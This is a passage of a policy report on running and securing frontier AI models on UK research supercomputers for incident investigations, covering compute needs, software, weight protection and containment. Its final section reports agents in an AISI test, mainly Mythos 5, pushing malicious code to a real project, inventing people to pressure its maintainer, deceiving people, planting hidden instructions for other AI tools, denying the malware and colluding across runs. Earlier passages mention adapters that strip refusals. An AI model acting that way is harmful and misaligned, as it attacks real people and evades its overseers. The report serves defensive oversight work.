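BriCS has measured how splitting a model across nodes affects its speed on Isambard-AI. The test appears in *Distributed vLLM Inference*, BriCS's guide to running large models with vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program. BriCS sent GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI open-weight model whose weights take up about 70 GB, 2,560 requests, up to 512 at a time, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. The model produced 17,909 tokens a second on one node and 10,494 on two nodes with every layer split across all eight GPUs.

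Doubling the hardware therefore cut the output by 41 per cent. The test is harsh because GPT-OSS-120B fits on a single GPU and gains little from being split. BriCS suggests that communication delays caused the loss, or that there were too few requests to keep eight GPUs busy. It recommends trying pipeline parallelism but does not publish a result for it.

The usual compromise is to split each layer among the GPUs inside a node and give each node its own block of layers, so that most data moves over the fast links within nodes. But a single conversation then uses only one node at a time. Investigators would need to run many conversations at once to keep all the nodes busy, which suits large batches of tests but not a researcher questioning the model by hand.

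### Fitting Mistral Large 4 into memory

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, is a good example because investigators could download it today. The company put the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The licence allows further training, but offering the model to others as a service requires a separate commercial licence.

The model has 1.05 trillion weights but uses only 52 billion of them for each token (Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026)). It contains 128 smaller networks, called experts, and selects four of them for each token, plus one that it always uses. This reduces the arithmetic about twentyfold but doesn't save memory, because all the experts must stay loaded in case the next token needs different ones.

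At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the model takes up 2,100 GB. Dividing by 96 GB per superchip gives 21.9, so the model needs at least 22 superchips, which means six nodes. Developers often use fewer bits per weight, a practice called quantisation, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. The table gives the minimum for each machine.

| Bits per weight | Size of weights | Isambard-AI | Dawn | Zenith |
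|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,100 GB | 22 superchips, 6 nodes | 17 GPUs, 5 nodes | 8 GPUs, 1 node |
| 8 | 1,050 GB | 11 superchips, 3 nodes | 9 GPUs, 3 nodes | 4 GPUs, 1 node |
| 4 | 525 GB | 6 superchips, 2 nodes | 5 GPUs, 2 nodes | 2 GPUs, 1 node |

These minimums leave too little room to use the model properly. Six nodes of Isambard-AI have 2,304 GB of GPU memory, so 204 GB would remain after loading the 16-bit weights. By default, vLLM leaves about a tenth of GPU memory unused as a safety margin, which would take up all of the remaining 204 GB.

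The model also needs working memory for each conversation. To avoid recomputing everything for each new token, it stores some numbers for every earlier token, known as the key-value cache. In a conventional design, the cache for one token takes up:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 405B, an older open-weight model from Meta, has 126 layers, eight key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, so its key-value cache takes up about 516 kilobytes per token at 16 bits. Many newer models compress the cache to 100 kilobytes per token or less. Mistral AI doesn't give these details on its page for Large 4, so the 100 kilobytes used here is an assumption.

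On that assumption, a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 10 GB of cache, and one of a million tokens, the longest the model accepts, needs 100 GB. Eight nodes of Isambard-AI would have about 665 GB free after the weights and the safety margin, enough for 66 conversations of 100,000 tokens or six of a million. If the cache were as large as Llama's, the same space would hold only 12 of the shorter conversations or one of the longer ones.

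Eight nodes also make the model easier to divide. The layers must normally split evenly into blocks, and each layer's attention heads, which relate tokens to one another, must split evenly across the GPUs sharing that layer. Powers of two often allow this, but six or seven nodes might not.

Six Dawn nodes have the same total memory as eight Isambard-AI nodes and would be 2.3 per cent of Dawn, the smaller machine. The provisional limit of 64 GPUs per user would allow two copies of the model, each on six nodes. Zenith has the most convenient hardware for a model of this size, because an 8-bit copy would fit on one node, with about 1,020 GB free for conversations, and would not have to send data between nodes. A 16-bit copy would barely fit on one node and would be better on two.

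A quantised copy can behave slightly differently from the original, which could matter if the behaviour under investigation is rare, so investigators should not choose the number of bits for convenience alone. If the attacker ran an 8-bit copy, investigators should test an 8-bit copy too. If they don't know which version the attacker ran, they could run early tests on a quantised copy and repeat the important ones at 16 bits.

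On Isambard-AI, 4-bit weights would take up less memory than 8-bit ones but run at about the same speed. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide to the previous model, explains that the newest Nvidia GPUs have circuits for 4-bit arithmetic but the H100 does not.

The sizes of most closed models are secret. At 16 bits, a model five times the size of Mistral Large 4 would need at least 110 superchips, or 28 nodes, which is about 2 per cent of Isambard-AI. The machine should therefore have enough memory to hold a leading model.

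### How much computing each analysis needs

The estimates below assume that a copy of Mistral Large 4 runs at 16 bits on eight Isambard-AI nodes. The most uncertain assumption is that one copy would produce 2,000 tokens a second in total. Mistral Large 4 uses about ten times as many weights per token as GPT-OSS-120B, and dividing BriCS's single-node result for GPT-OSS-120B by ten gives about 1,800 tokens a second. Eight nodes should be faster than one, but communication between them could cancel much of the gain. At 4,000 tokens a second, testing and recording would take half as long.

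Investigators could use a smaller model to read records. METR made twelve passes through transcripts that may have totalled 6.5 billion tokens. In BriCS's test, one node running GPT-OSS-120B processed 35,818 tokens a second, counting input and output. At that rate, one node would take about 25 days to make all twelve passes, and 64 nodes would take nine and a half hours.

Those 64 nodes would process about 137 million tokens a minute, more than three times OpenAI's initial limit for METR and about a third of its final one. However, GPT-OSS-120B is much weaker than the model METR used, and investigators would have to feed it long transcripts in pieces. A better open-weight model would probably be slower.

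Behavioural testing can use almost any number of GPUs, because each test runs separately. The number of tests needed depends mainly on how rare the behaviour is. If a model attacks in one run in 10,000, the chance of seeing no attacks in *n* runs is 0.9999 to the power of *n*, which falls to 5 per cent at about 30,000 runs. Investigators who saw no attacks in 30,000 runs could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below one in 10,000 in the situations they had tested. They would need only about 30 runs to be equally confident that the rate was below one in ten.

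If each run produces 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, 30,000 runs would produce three billion tokens. At 2,000 tokens a second, one copy of the model would take 17 days to generate them, and eight copies on 64 nodes would take 52 hours. At that speed, each copy could run 100 conversations at once, with each conversation getting about 20 tokens a second. If the conversations were at different stages and averaged 50,000 tokens, the 100 conversations would need about 500 GB of working memory, which would fit.

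Extra GPUs would not make a single run much shorter. Generating 100,000 tokens at 20 tokens a second takes 83 minutes, and the agent would also wait for its commands to finish. Investigators could get a first answer about a common behaviour in an afternoon. Adding nodes would help only once they had more tests than one copy of the model could run at once.

Recording the model's internal activity needs more storage than the other analyses but not many GPUs. If the model had 100 layers and investigators saved 10,000 numbers from each, at two bytes per number, they would save 2 megabytes per token. For 1,000 transcripts of 100,000 tokens, they would need 200 terabytes, about 1 per cent of Isambard-AI's main storage. One copy of the model could produce the recordings in about 14 hours. Saving only five layers would reduce the storage to 10 terabytes, though investigators might not know in advance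 which five they need. They would also have to use large files to stay within BriCS's limit on the number of files.

Those figures cover only the recording. To find useful patterns, researchers often train a second, smaller network to separate the recorded numbers into features that people can interpret. They would have to train another such network for each new model, and would still need to work out what the features meant.

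Further training varies most in how much hardware it needs, depending on how many weights investigators change. In a common method for retraining all of them, the GPUs hold 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for the correction that training computes for it, and 12 for a more precise copy and running averages. Mistral Large 4 would therefore need 16,800 GB, which takes at least 175 superchips. Investigators would also need memory for intermediate results, so 64 nodes, or 256 superchips, would be a reasonable choice.

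Training takes roughly six calculations per active weight per token, so 100 million tokens would take about 31 billion billion calculations. If each superchip managed 100 trillion calculations a second, about a tenth of its GPU's 16-bit rating, 256 of them would finish in 20 minutes. Investigators would still need hundreds of GPUs to have enough memory, and they would spend far longer preparing the data and checking the result.

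They could often avoid this by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. An adapter with 1 per cent as many weights as the model would need about 168 GB for training, so the whole job could fit on the same eight nodes and would take under three hours on the same assumptions. Adapters are often enough to remove a model's refusals, but they might be less reliable for removing behaviour that the developer's training had reinforced over a long period.

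| Analysis | Superchips | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 6.5 billion tokens of records twelve times, using GPT-OSS-120B | 256 | 9.5 hours | 2,400 |
| Run 30,000 behavioural tests | 256, as eight copies | 52 hours | 13,300 |
| Record internal activity for 100 million tokens | 32 | 14 hours | 440 |
| Train an adapter on 100 million tokens | 32 | 2.7 hours | 87 |
| Retrain all the weights on 100 million tokens | 256 | 20 minutes | 87 |

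Together these analyses would use about 16,300 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of what 256 superchips supply in two weeks. Investigators would need some of the rest for failed attempts and follow-up questions. They could also do a useful investigation with only 13 nodes, about 1 per cent of Isambard-AI. They could run one full copy of the model, record its internal activity and train an adapter, but 30,000 tests would take 17 days and they could not retrain all the weights.

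Training by trial and error would need more computing power than anything in the table. The model would have to attempt thousands of tasks and learn from its score on each. Investigators might need 64 nodes for the training and another 64 for copies of the model that attempt the tasks, which together make up more than 9 per cent of Isambard-AI. They might train a model this way to reproduce how it learned to cheat, but the developer would be better placed to do this.

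### Software for three kinds of hardware

The program that runs a model's weights depends on the chip, although the weights do not. Each of the three machines uses GPUs from a different company, so AISI would have to prepare and test its software separately for each.

Isambard-AI has the most familiar GPUs, made by Nvidia, which are the usual choice for open-weight models. BriCS's guide covers the main part of the machine but not the older Phase 1. Isambard-AI uses Arm central processors, whereas most servers use x86 processors from Intel or AMD. Programs built for x86 will not run on Arm, and BriCS warns users that they have to rebuild them or find Arm versions. The main AI programs already have Arm versions, but a specialised tool from a security company may not.

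A replica of a hospital's network, for instance, would probably include Windows servers and medical software built for x86, so it would have to run on other computers. Isambard 3, another supercomputer that BriCS runs, has 25 x86 nodes, which might be enough for a small replica.

The best published guide for Dawn was written for Aurora, a supercomputer at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) near Chicago that uses the same family of Intel GPUs. ALCF's *Inference with vLLM on Aurora* shows how to run Llama 3.1 405B on two nodes by giving each node its own block of layers and splitting each layer across the GPUs in that node. Each of these GPUs has two tiles with 64 GB of memory each, and software normally treats each tile as a separate GPU.

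The guide is encouraging, but investigators could not copy it directly. Its example uses Llama 3.1 405B, which has about two-fifths as many weights as Mistral Large 4, and limits conversations to 8,192 tokens, far too few for a long agent transcript. ALCF also lists a fault that can stop a model from starting on its first run, and provides a script to work around it. Problems like this are easy to fix on a normal day but could cause harmful delays during an attack. Intel GPUs may also get support for a newly released model late, or not at all.

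Zenith's AMD GPUs should be easier to use than Dawn's. The University of Cambridge tells users that programs written for Nvidia GPUs in PyTorch, the most common software for building AI models, generally run unchanged on Zenith. But torchrun, a standard tool for starting PyTorch jobs, works only within one node because communication between nodes fails. Users can start multi-node jobs in two other ways, and an 8-bit copy of Mistral Large 4 would need only one node.

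*vLLM/SGLang on AMD GPUs Tutorial*, from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), covers running models on one or several nodes with Slurm. Cambridge might be able to adapt it for Zenith.

No one appears to have published results for a trillion-weight model on any of the three AIRR machines. Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, has published a guide to running Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model of about that size, across two nodes with Nvidia H200 GPUs. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory, so the same approach should work on Isambard-AI, but each copy of the model would need more nodes and the links between them would matter more.

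Speeds measured on other machines may not apply to Isambard-AI. BriCS caps each superchip at 660 watts, shared between the GPU and the central processor, whereas an H100 in an ordinary server can use up to 700 watts by itself. AISI would learn more from timing a large model on Isambard-AI than from results from other machines.

### Closed models

A closed model would probably be the hardest to get running. The developer usually runs it on a private serving system that divides the weights, manages the cache and applies safety filters. Some developers also use chips that Isambard-AI doesn't have. Google runs Gemini on its own processors, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. The weight files might therefore arrive in a private format arranged for those chips.

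The developer could supply a version of its own system built for Nvidia GPUs and Arm processors, if it had one. It could instead write a simple version of the model in PyTorch, which would run slowly but be easier to move, or its engineers could work with AISI to adapt the model for vLLM. If they had prepared nothing beforehand, this could easily take days or weeks, depending on how unusual the model was.

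Investigators would also need to check that the copy behaved like the original. The developer could run a few hundred prompts on its own system and record the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. AISI could then run the same prompts in Bristol and compare the results. Small differences would be normal because different chips round numbers differently, but large ones would suggest a mistake in the conversion. Without this check, investigators might attribute behaviour to the model that their own software had caused.

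Even an accurate copy of the model might not reproduce the incident, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the program that passes its commands to other computers. OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face attack suggested that these matter a great deal, so investigators should ask for them as well as the weights.

### What AISI could prepare in advance

BriCS has already done some of this work for GPT-OSS-120B. It keeps the weights in a shared folder on Isambard-AI, along with working scripts for one node and for two. AISI could do the same for the largest open-weight models, starting with Mistral Large 4 and the leading Chinese ones. For each model, it would need to find a working way to divide the weights, measure the speed and save a complete copy of the software, so that nobody has to download anything during an incident.

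AISI would also have to keep that software up to date. vLLM has a new release about every two weeks, and a recent model may need a version that vLLM's developers have not finished testing. AISI could keep the last version known to work for each model and try the newest one whenever a major model came out. After BriCS updated the machine, a short automatic test would show whether the saved versions still ran.

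The recording and training programs need separate preparation. vLLM is built to produce replies quickly and doesn't normally save the model's internal activity, so researchers often use slower PyTorch programs for that. These may work on a small model but fail on one spread across eight nodes. AISI should test the recording and training programs at full size, including a brief attempt to retrain all the weights, because memory is most likely to run out during retraining.

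Loading the model is another delay that AISI could measure. In theory, eight nodes could read its 2.1 terabytes of weights from the main storage in about three seconds. But BriCS allows several minutes to start GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are a thirtieth of the size, on two nodes. Jobs are limited to 24 hours, so investigators would have to reload the model at least once a day unless BriCS made an exception. Every Dawn node has 14 terabytes of local storage, enough for several models, but only some Isambard-AI nodes have local drives, with 3.84 terabytes each.

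For closed models, AISI could ask each developer now whether it has a version that runs on Nvidia GPUs and Arm processors and, if not, how long it would take to make one. The developer could test the conversion on its own premises, perhaps with a smaller model of the same design, without sending any weights to Britain. AISI could then practise with an open-weight model, so that only the final copy would have to be made and checked in an emergency.

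## Protecting model weights on a shared university machine

A developer would want to know who else could access its closed model before sending a copy to Isambard-AI in Bristol. The machine has about 3,800 users, and university staff administer it. It is probably secure enough for open-weight models, and some closed models could run on nodes that operators had isolated from other users. A model that a foreign intelligence service would work hard to steal probably should not be put on the machine.

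### What investigators would have to protect

A developer cannot recall stolen weights. The thief could run the model without safeguards or monitoring, train away its refusals and give copies to anyone.

Even if the model were open-weight, investigators would have to protect the victim's logs, which might contain working passwords and, if the victim were a hospital, patients' records. If AISI trained an open-weight model to stop refusing requests for help with attacks, the altered copy would also need protection, even though anyone could download the original.

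Bristol built the machine mainly for open research, and McIntosh-Smith and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it should welcome all users. UKRI tells Gateway applicants to use official work email addresses, not Gmail, and expects due diligence on foreign collaborators. These checks should stop casual impostors, but they would not stop a malicious student or employee with a genuine address.

After UKRI approves a project, the project's leader can invite other people to join. Williams and Alam explained in 2024 that the leader has to confirm that whoever registers is the person invited. Bristol has about 850 projects, so it is relying on the judgement of hundreds of leaders. That is reasonable for a research machine, because a spy would gain little from most of the work on it, but the weights of a leading closed model would be a much more tempting target.

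### The intrusions of May 2020

In May 2020 intruders broke into shared research supercomputers across Europe, including ARCHER in Edinburgh. HPE, which later built Isambard-AI, found traces of an attack method that another site had warned it about. EPCC, the centre that ran ARCHER, took the service offline on 11 May and restored it on 21 May (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020, *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*).

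The intruders moved between centres using researchers' SSH keys. SSH, the usual program for logging in to a supercomputer, lets a user keep a private key in a file instead of typing a password each time. The key works on every machine that holds the matching public key. A passphrase protects the file, but users can leave the passphrase blank. According to the security company Duo, the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich found that intruders had used keys with blank passphrases from accounts at other sites, then exploited a software flaw to gain administrator rights.

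Researchers often have accounts at several centres. SSH keeps a list of the machines they have visited, and many users also have a file that lists the username and key to use on each one. An intruder who took over one account could read these files to see which machines to try next (Davenport, 2026). Davenport, who led the University of Bath's response to the attack, notes in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* that administrators could not have spotted the weak keys, because they cannot tell whether a key stored elsewhere has a passphrase.

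Bath took its supercomputer, Balena, offline on 13 May and restored it on 22 May. Investigators on another affected machine had found two hidden programs; one gave the intruder full control and the other was probably for altering logs. The original Isambard, which predates Isambard-AI, also went offline, but its operators found no evidence of a break-in, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). Machines in Dresden and Stuttgart were still down more than two weeks after the attacks began.

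The intruders' aim is unclear. WeLiveSecurity (2020) reported that the incident team of the European Grid Infrastructure, a network of research computing centres, investigated two of the break-ins and found that the attacker had used the machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage, and Duo noted that some of the sites showed no sign of mining. Leibniz found no evidence that anyone had read or changed users' data. Bath could not tell whether the intruders had taken anything.

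That uncertainty would worry a developer more than the length of the outage. Someone with administrator rights on a machine holding model weights might be able to copy them and alter the logs, and the operators might never find out. Davenport wrote in June 2026 that people without access to classified information still did not know what the software flaw was.

EPCC reset every user's password and SSH key, changed the administrators' credentials, restored local files to their state before the attack and added monitoring. Users then had to log in with both a password and a key. Self-service account requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, mostly because of the resets. Simpson, Beech-Brandt and colleagues (2020) wrote in the *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* that EPCC had worked out the root causes of the attack by the autumn and tightened security throughout the service.

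Communication was poor too. The warning about the attack started in Jülich, Germany, and passed through the manufacturer's German and British offices before it reached Edinburgh. At Bath, a spam filter caught emails about the incident. Universities without a link to one of the regional supercomputers heard even less.

Operators still sometimes have to shut out all their users at once. Heidelberg University disabled every login node on its Helix supercomputer because of a Linux security flaw, apparently in April 2026 (Heidelberg University's *HPC not available due to linux security vulnerability*). A similar shutdown in Bristol during an investigation could lose AISI days of work, even if nobody had touched the weights.

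### How people log in to Isambard-AI

Bristol's login system should block the main route that the 2020 intruders used, because it doesn't rely on keys that stay valid for years. A web portal sends each user to their own institution's login page, where they enter their usual password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The portal then checks that they belong to a current project, and Bristol issues a signed SSH certificate that soon expires, so a thief who copied it could use it only for a short time.

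Users connect through a bastion, a small computer that does nothing but pass approved logins to the machines behind it. Williams and Alam described it as "very thin, locked down, actively patched". It runs little software, so an attacker has few flaws to exploit.

An attacker could still get in through a user's laptop while the user was logged in. Bristol also trusts each institution to identify its own people, so someone who took over a university's login system might be able to impersonate any of its Isambard-AI users.

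Administrators log in by a completely separate route. Their accounts are on Amazon's cloud service, and they connect through an encrypted private network after a second identity check. They get only the permissions their task requires, for a limited time. These controls should make it much harder for someone with a stolen user account to become an administrator. A British security agency might be uneasy that an American company hosts the accounts that control the machine.

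Bristol sends logs from all its systems to an off-site security centre, so an intruder who took over Isambard-AI could stop it sending new entries but could not easily delete the old ones. The university's monitoring system can also use the logs to trigger a "kill switch" that cuts the network connection.

Physical security is harder to assess because the university does not seem to have published details of its guards, locks or alarms. The machine stands on a former car park in a science park, inside a compound of about 550 square metres. The design set aside some of that space for physical security equipment. Someone who got inside could try to remove the drives, so it would be important to encrypt any weights stored on them.

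Most of these details come from April 2024, when Bristol had installed only the first 168 superchips. Williams and Alam listed incident response, security monitoring, staff training and penetration testing (hiring experts to try to break in) as unfinished. Bristol has presumably done much of this since, but does not appear to have published any test results.

### Separating one project from another

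Ordinary jobs on Isambard-AI share a network, storage and management software. The network hardware can group nodes into virtual networks and label every packet of data with its group. It blocks packets from outside the group, and users can neither see nor change the labels. A program on someone else's nodes should therefore be unable to read traffic between AISI's nodes.

Bristol can also make a group of users into a tenant, with its own nodes, its own login computer and an administrator who controls only that part of the machine. But when McIntosh-Smith and colleagues described the system, it offered only "soft" multi-tenancy, with plans for a harder version. Under soft multi-tenancy, tenants still share important parts of the system, and the operator assumes they are not determined to attack one another. Bristol's own administrators also keep authority over every tenant.

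Storage may be the weakest point. The main storage servers are hard to take over because users cannot run programs on them. But someone who gained administrator rights on an ordinary node, as the intruders did in 2020, might be able to read other projects' files, depending on how Bristol has set up the storage. Weights would be better kept on the machine's second storage system, which holds about 3.6 petabytes and is designed to keep different tenants' data apart.

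AISI could instead keep the weights on the local drives that some nodes have, which the designers intended partly for sensitive work. A full 16-bit copy of Mistral Large 4 would fit on one of these drives. Eight drives would hold about 31 terabytes in total, enough to record the model's internal activity in a few layers, but AISI would have to use the shared storage to record all of them.

### FRIDGE

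Health researchers have a similar problem, and their solution may suit AISI. They often have to analyse patients' records inside a trusted research environment (TRE), a secure system that controls who can see the data and what leaves. Few TREs have powerful computers. Supercomputers make poor TREs because, as Madge of the Alan Turing Institute points out, they are shared, public systems with few controls on data going in or out.

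The Turing Institute and its partners are developing FRIDGE to extend an existing TRE into part of an AIRR supercomputer. *FRIDGE* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes the process. The university first isolates a group of nodes so that they cannot reach the internet or the rest of the supercomputer. It then hands control of them to the organisation that runs the TRE, which sets them up under its own security rules. Finally, that organisation connects them to its existing system through an encrypted tunnel, and the two parts can communicate only with each other.

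For an AI investigation, AISI would act as the TRE operator. BriCS would isolate eight nodes, and AISI would load the model and connect the nodes to its own secure servers. Investigators would log in through AISI, not through the portal other users share. This should protect a hospital's logs particularly well, because FRIDGE's designers had patients' records in mind.

FRIDGE was still new in 2026. DARE UK, a programme that funds secure ways to use sensitive data, said the team would install it on Dawn, then test it on Isambard-AI. A follow-up project will connect secure systems at the Turing Institute and King's College London to both machines for studies of heart scans, brain scans and breast cancer, according to DARE UK's *Research Exemplars*. In February, O'Reilly said other centres could try FRIDGE from the summer. He said one remaining challenge was fitting it into DSIT's process for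 allocating AIRR time.

UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith on the Gateway route on 15 October, so the team may need to adapt its work on Dawn for Zenith. There seems to be no public evidence that AISI has used FRIDGE or plans to.

Because the weights are so large, AISI could also slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave the isolated nodes. At one megabit a second, a thief would need more than six months to send out 2.1 terabytes, or about seven weeks for a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. The limit would hardly affect investigators who only needed to read the model's replies, since eight copies producing 2,000 tokens a second each would generate about half a megabit of text a second.

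Limiting the speed of outgoing data would give much less protection to small files. An adapter with 1 per cent as many weights as Mistral Large 4 would take up about 21 gigabytes, which a thief could send out in two days. If the adapter removed the model's refusals, anyone with the open-weight original could combine the two. A thief could send out a hospital's stolen passwords in less than a second. AISI would therefore need to check what data leaves the machine as well as limit the speed.

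FRIDGE's main weakness is that it relies on the university to honour the agreement. O'Reilly says that the supercomputer's operators are not legally allowed to look inside the isolated nodes but would still be technically able to. He warns that FRIDGE may not be sufficient for highly sensitive data. A developer would have to trust at least the few BriCS administrators with access to those nodes, and an attacker who took over one of their accounts might also be able to look inside.

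### Encrypting a model while it runs

Confidential computing is the technical answer to that weakness. Ordinary encryption protects data on a drive or a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before using them, and an administrator may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing hardware blocks everyone outside the protected program, including administrators, from accessing that memory. The hardware can also produce a signed record of the software it is running, which a developer could check before sending the key to decrypt its weights.

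Isambard-AI probably cannot hide model weights from its administrators. Nvidia supports confidential computing on the H100 in servers with suitable Intel or AMD central processors. The Arm processor in each of Isambard-AI's superchips appears to lack the matching feature, so even a model small enough to fit on one superchip would probably be exposed.

A large model would be harder still to protect, because the GPUs running it constantly exchange data. Eight nodes contain 32 GPUs, and every link between them would need encryption or some other protection. Nvidia's confidential mode for several H100s in one server does not encrypt the fast links between GPUs. It also normally prevents network cards from reading GPU memory directly, which is how supercomputers move data quickly between nodes. Newer Nvidia chips can encrypt the links between GPUs, so a future AIRR machine could protect large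 models better.

The Turing Institute's TRUSTEE project is studying how current chips could add confidential computing to the isolated part of a supercomputer, which would prevent the operators from seeing the data even if they broke the agreement. DARE UK's *Next-Gen Catalysts* describes the project as still exploring the approach. In his February talk, O'Reilly asked supercomputer operators whether their processors supported confidential computing. Cambridge does not appear to offer it on Dawn or Zenith.

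Until that changes, investigators could reduce the number of people who can see the weights, but some of the people who run the machine would still be able to see them.

### Certificates and the next AIRR machine

A certificate would give a developer some assurance from an outside assessor. DSIT's invitation to host the next AIRR machine lists three security standards. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and Cyber Essentials Plus is a British scheme in which assessors test basic defences. NCSC designed the third, the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), for important public services, and DSIT wants an "enhanced" version adapted to supercomputers.

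| Standard | What DSIT asks of the next host | What is public about Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | A certificate, or a credible plan to get one by December 2028 | No certificate found |
| Cyber Essentials Plus | A certificate, or a credible plan to get one by December 2028 | No certificate found |
| Enhanced CAF | Ability to meet it, with no date given | The designers took the CAF into account, but no assessment seems to be public |

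Bristol may hold certificates it has not advertised. Jisc, which runs the UK's academic network, has ISO 27001 certification for the system that lets people log in with their university accounts. Isambard-AI uses that system, but the certificate does not cover the supercomputer.

DSIT's invitation sets a surprisingly late deadline for the two certificates. The first part of the new machine should start work in early 2028, so it could run for most of a year before its host had either one. The CAF requirement has no deadline, but it is more relevant to a crisis because it covers access control, monitoring, staff training and incident planning. The invitation is an early request for information, so the government could still ask the host to meet all three requirements before the machine opens.

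A university centre can meet these standards. By autumn 2020 EPCC had yearly ISO 27001 audits and had added ARCHER2, the successor to ARCHER, to their scope. It had also just renewed its certificate under Cyber Essentials, a more basic version of the Plus scheme, so it presumably held one when the intruders got in that May. An organisation can manage security properly and earn a certificate without being able to stop a skilled attacker.

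### How strong an attacker the machine could resist

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to which attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Roughly what they could spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and a few days |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target | $10,000 and several weeks |
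| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million and several months |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their ordinary operations | $10 million and a year |
| 5 | The same agencies in their highest-priority operations | $1 billion and several years |

Bristol set an ambitious security goal for Isambard-AI. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues wrote that the machine's security should protect against "sponsored hackers and corporate espionage", which would require at least level 3 and probably level 4. Nobody appears to have published an assessment of whether it meets that standard.

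Ordinary use of the machine probably falls around level 2, with some level 3 measures, such as strict control of administrators' accounts. RAND's advice for stopping more capable attackers includes keeping weights on a few tightly controlled systems, letting fewer people reach them and preparing for malicious insiders. The first two are hard to do on a machine with thousands of users. The 2020 intruders got into centres in several countries and seem to have used a flaw that nobody had yet fixed, so they would probably count as level 3 attackers.

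An isolated partition modelled on FRIDGE could bring a small part of Isambard-AI close to level 3. AISI would control who used it, and the limit on outgoing data would make it difficult to steal the weights quickly. The remaining risk would be insiders at Bristol. Vetting the few administrators who could reach the partition, and requiring two of them to approve any change, would help reduce that risk. Level 4 seems out of reach without much stronger physical security and hardware whose contents administrators cannot read.

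A developer should compare the university machine's security with its own, not with level 5, which RAND thought would take years to achieve and would need help from governments. Many employees at an AI company may also be able to access its models in some form. But a copy in Bristol would add to the developer's existing risks, because even a partition as secure as the company's own systems would give thieves a second place to steal the weights from.

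### Classified work

The British government classifies its information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. Only OFFICIAL applies to the Isambard machines, because they are a national research resource. OFFICIAL covers most government work, including some sensitive material that needs extra care. Its security rules are designed for attackers such as ordinary criminals and capable individual hackers, while the rules for SECRET are also designed for determined, highly capable attackers, including foreign states.

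AISI could probably treat a closed model's weights as sensitive OFFICIAL information, since a company's commercial secrets do not automatically become classified when the government receives them. The evidence might be a bigger obstacle to using Isambard-AI. If an intelligence agency had identified the attacker through secret sources, investigators would have to study that material on a separate classified system and use the supercomputer only for tests that did not reveal it.

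The model could also become classified partway through. If investigators found that it could break into a system the armed forces rely on, the government might decide that the test results, or even the altered copy of the model that produced them, were SECRET. AISI would then have to stop the work, move what it needed to a suitable site and wipe the drives in Bristol. It should agree with BriCS on how to do that before starting any such tests.

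### Which models could run there

| Model or evidence | Could it go on Isambard-AI? |
|---|---|
| An unaltered open-weight model | Yes, on ordinary nodes |
| An open-weight model that AISI has trained to be more dangerous | Yes, on isolated nodes |
| A victim's confidential logs | Probably, on isolated nodes with the victim's agreement |
| A closed model that is already on sale | Possibly, on isolated nodes with the developer's agreement |
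| An unreleased closed model with strong hacking skills | Probably not |
| SECRET or TOP SECRET material | No |

For an unaltered open-weight model, the operators would mainly need to make sure nobody tampered with the copy or the results. AISI can check the files against the developer's published hashes. It would still need to keep its questions private if they revealed details of the incident.

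Closed models are harder to judge. OpenAI might conceivably have let AISI host GPT-5.6 Sol on isolated nodes after the Hugging Face attack, because customers could already use the model through the API. But the weights would still have been valuable to thieves, so OpenAI would have had good reason to refuse. It would almost certainly not have sent the research model that carried out most of the attack, since it had stopped even its own researchers from using that model.

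AISI would have a stronger case if it could show developers that the partition worked. It could put a two-terabyte file of random numbers on isolated nodes and hire a team to steal it, starting with an ordinary user's account. The team could then try again with a BriCS administrator's access. If the team failed with the user account but succeeded with the administrator's access, AISI would know to spend its money on vetting and supervising administrators.

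## Preventing a model under test from acting outside

Isolated nodes would make a model harder to steal, but investigators would also have to stop the model from attacking anyone outside those nodes. AISI failed to do this in July 2026, when agents in one of its tests targeted real people and organisations over several days before anyone noticed. Investigators could avoid most of the danger on Isambard-AI by giving the model no route to the internet. They would still need to watch each test as it ran and know who could stop it at night.

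### The incident of 25 to 28 July 2026

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. It tested seven models over 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

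In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions during one long run. It apparently mistook an unrelated open-source project on GitHub for part of the challenge and tried to get malicious code into it. It invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, sent deceptive messages to real people, and left hidden instructions for other AI tools. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report that covers more than 34 hours of this run.

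Agents also helped one another across separate runs. One left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

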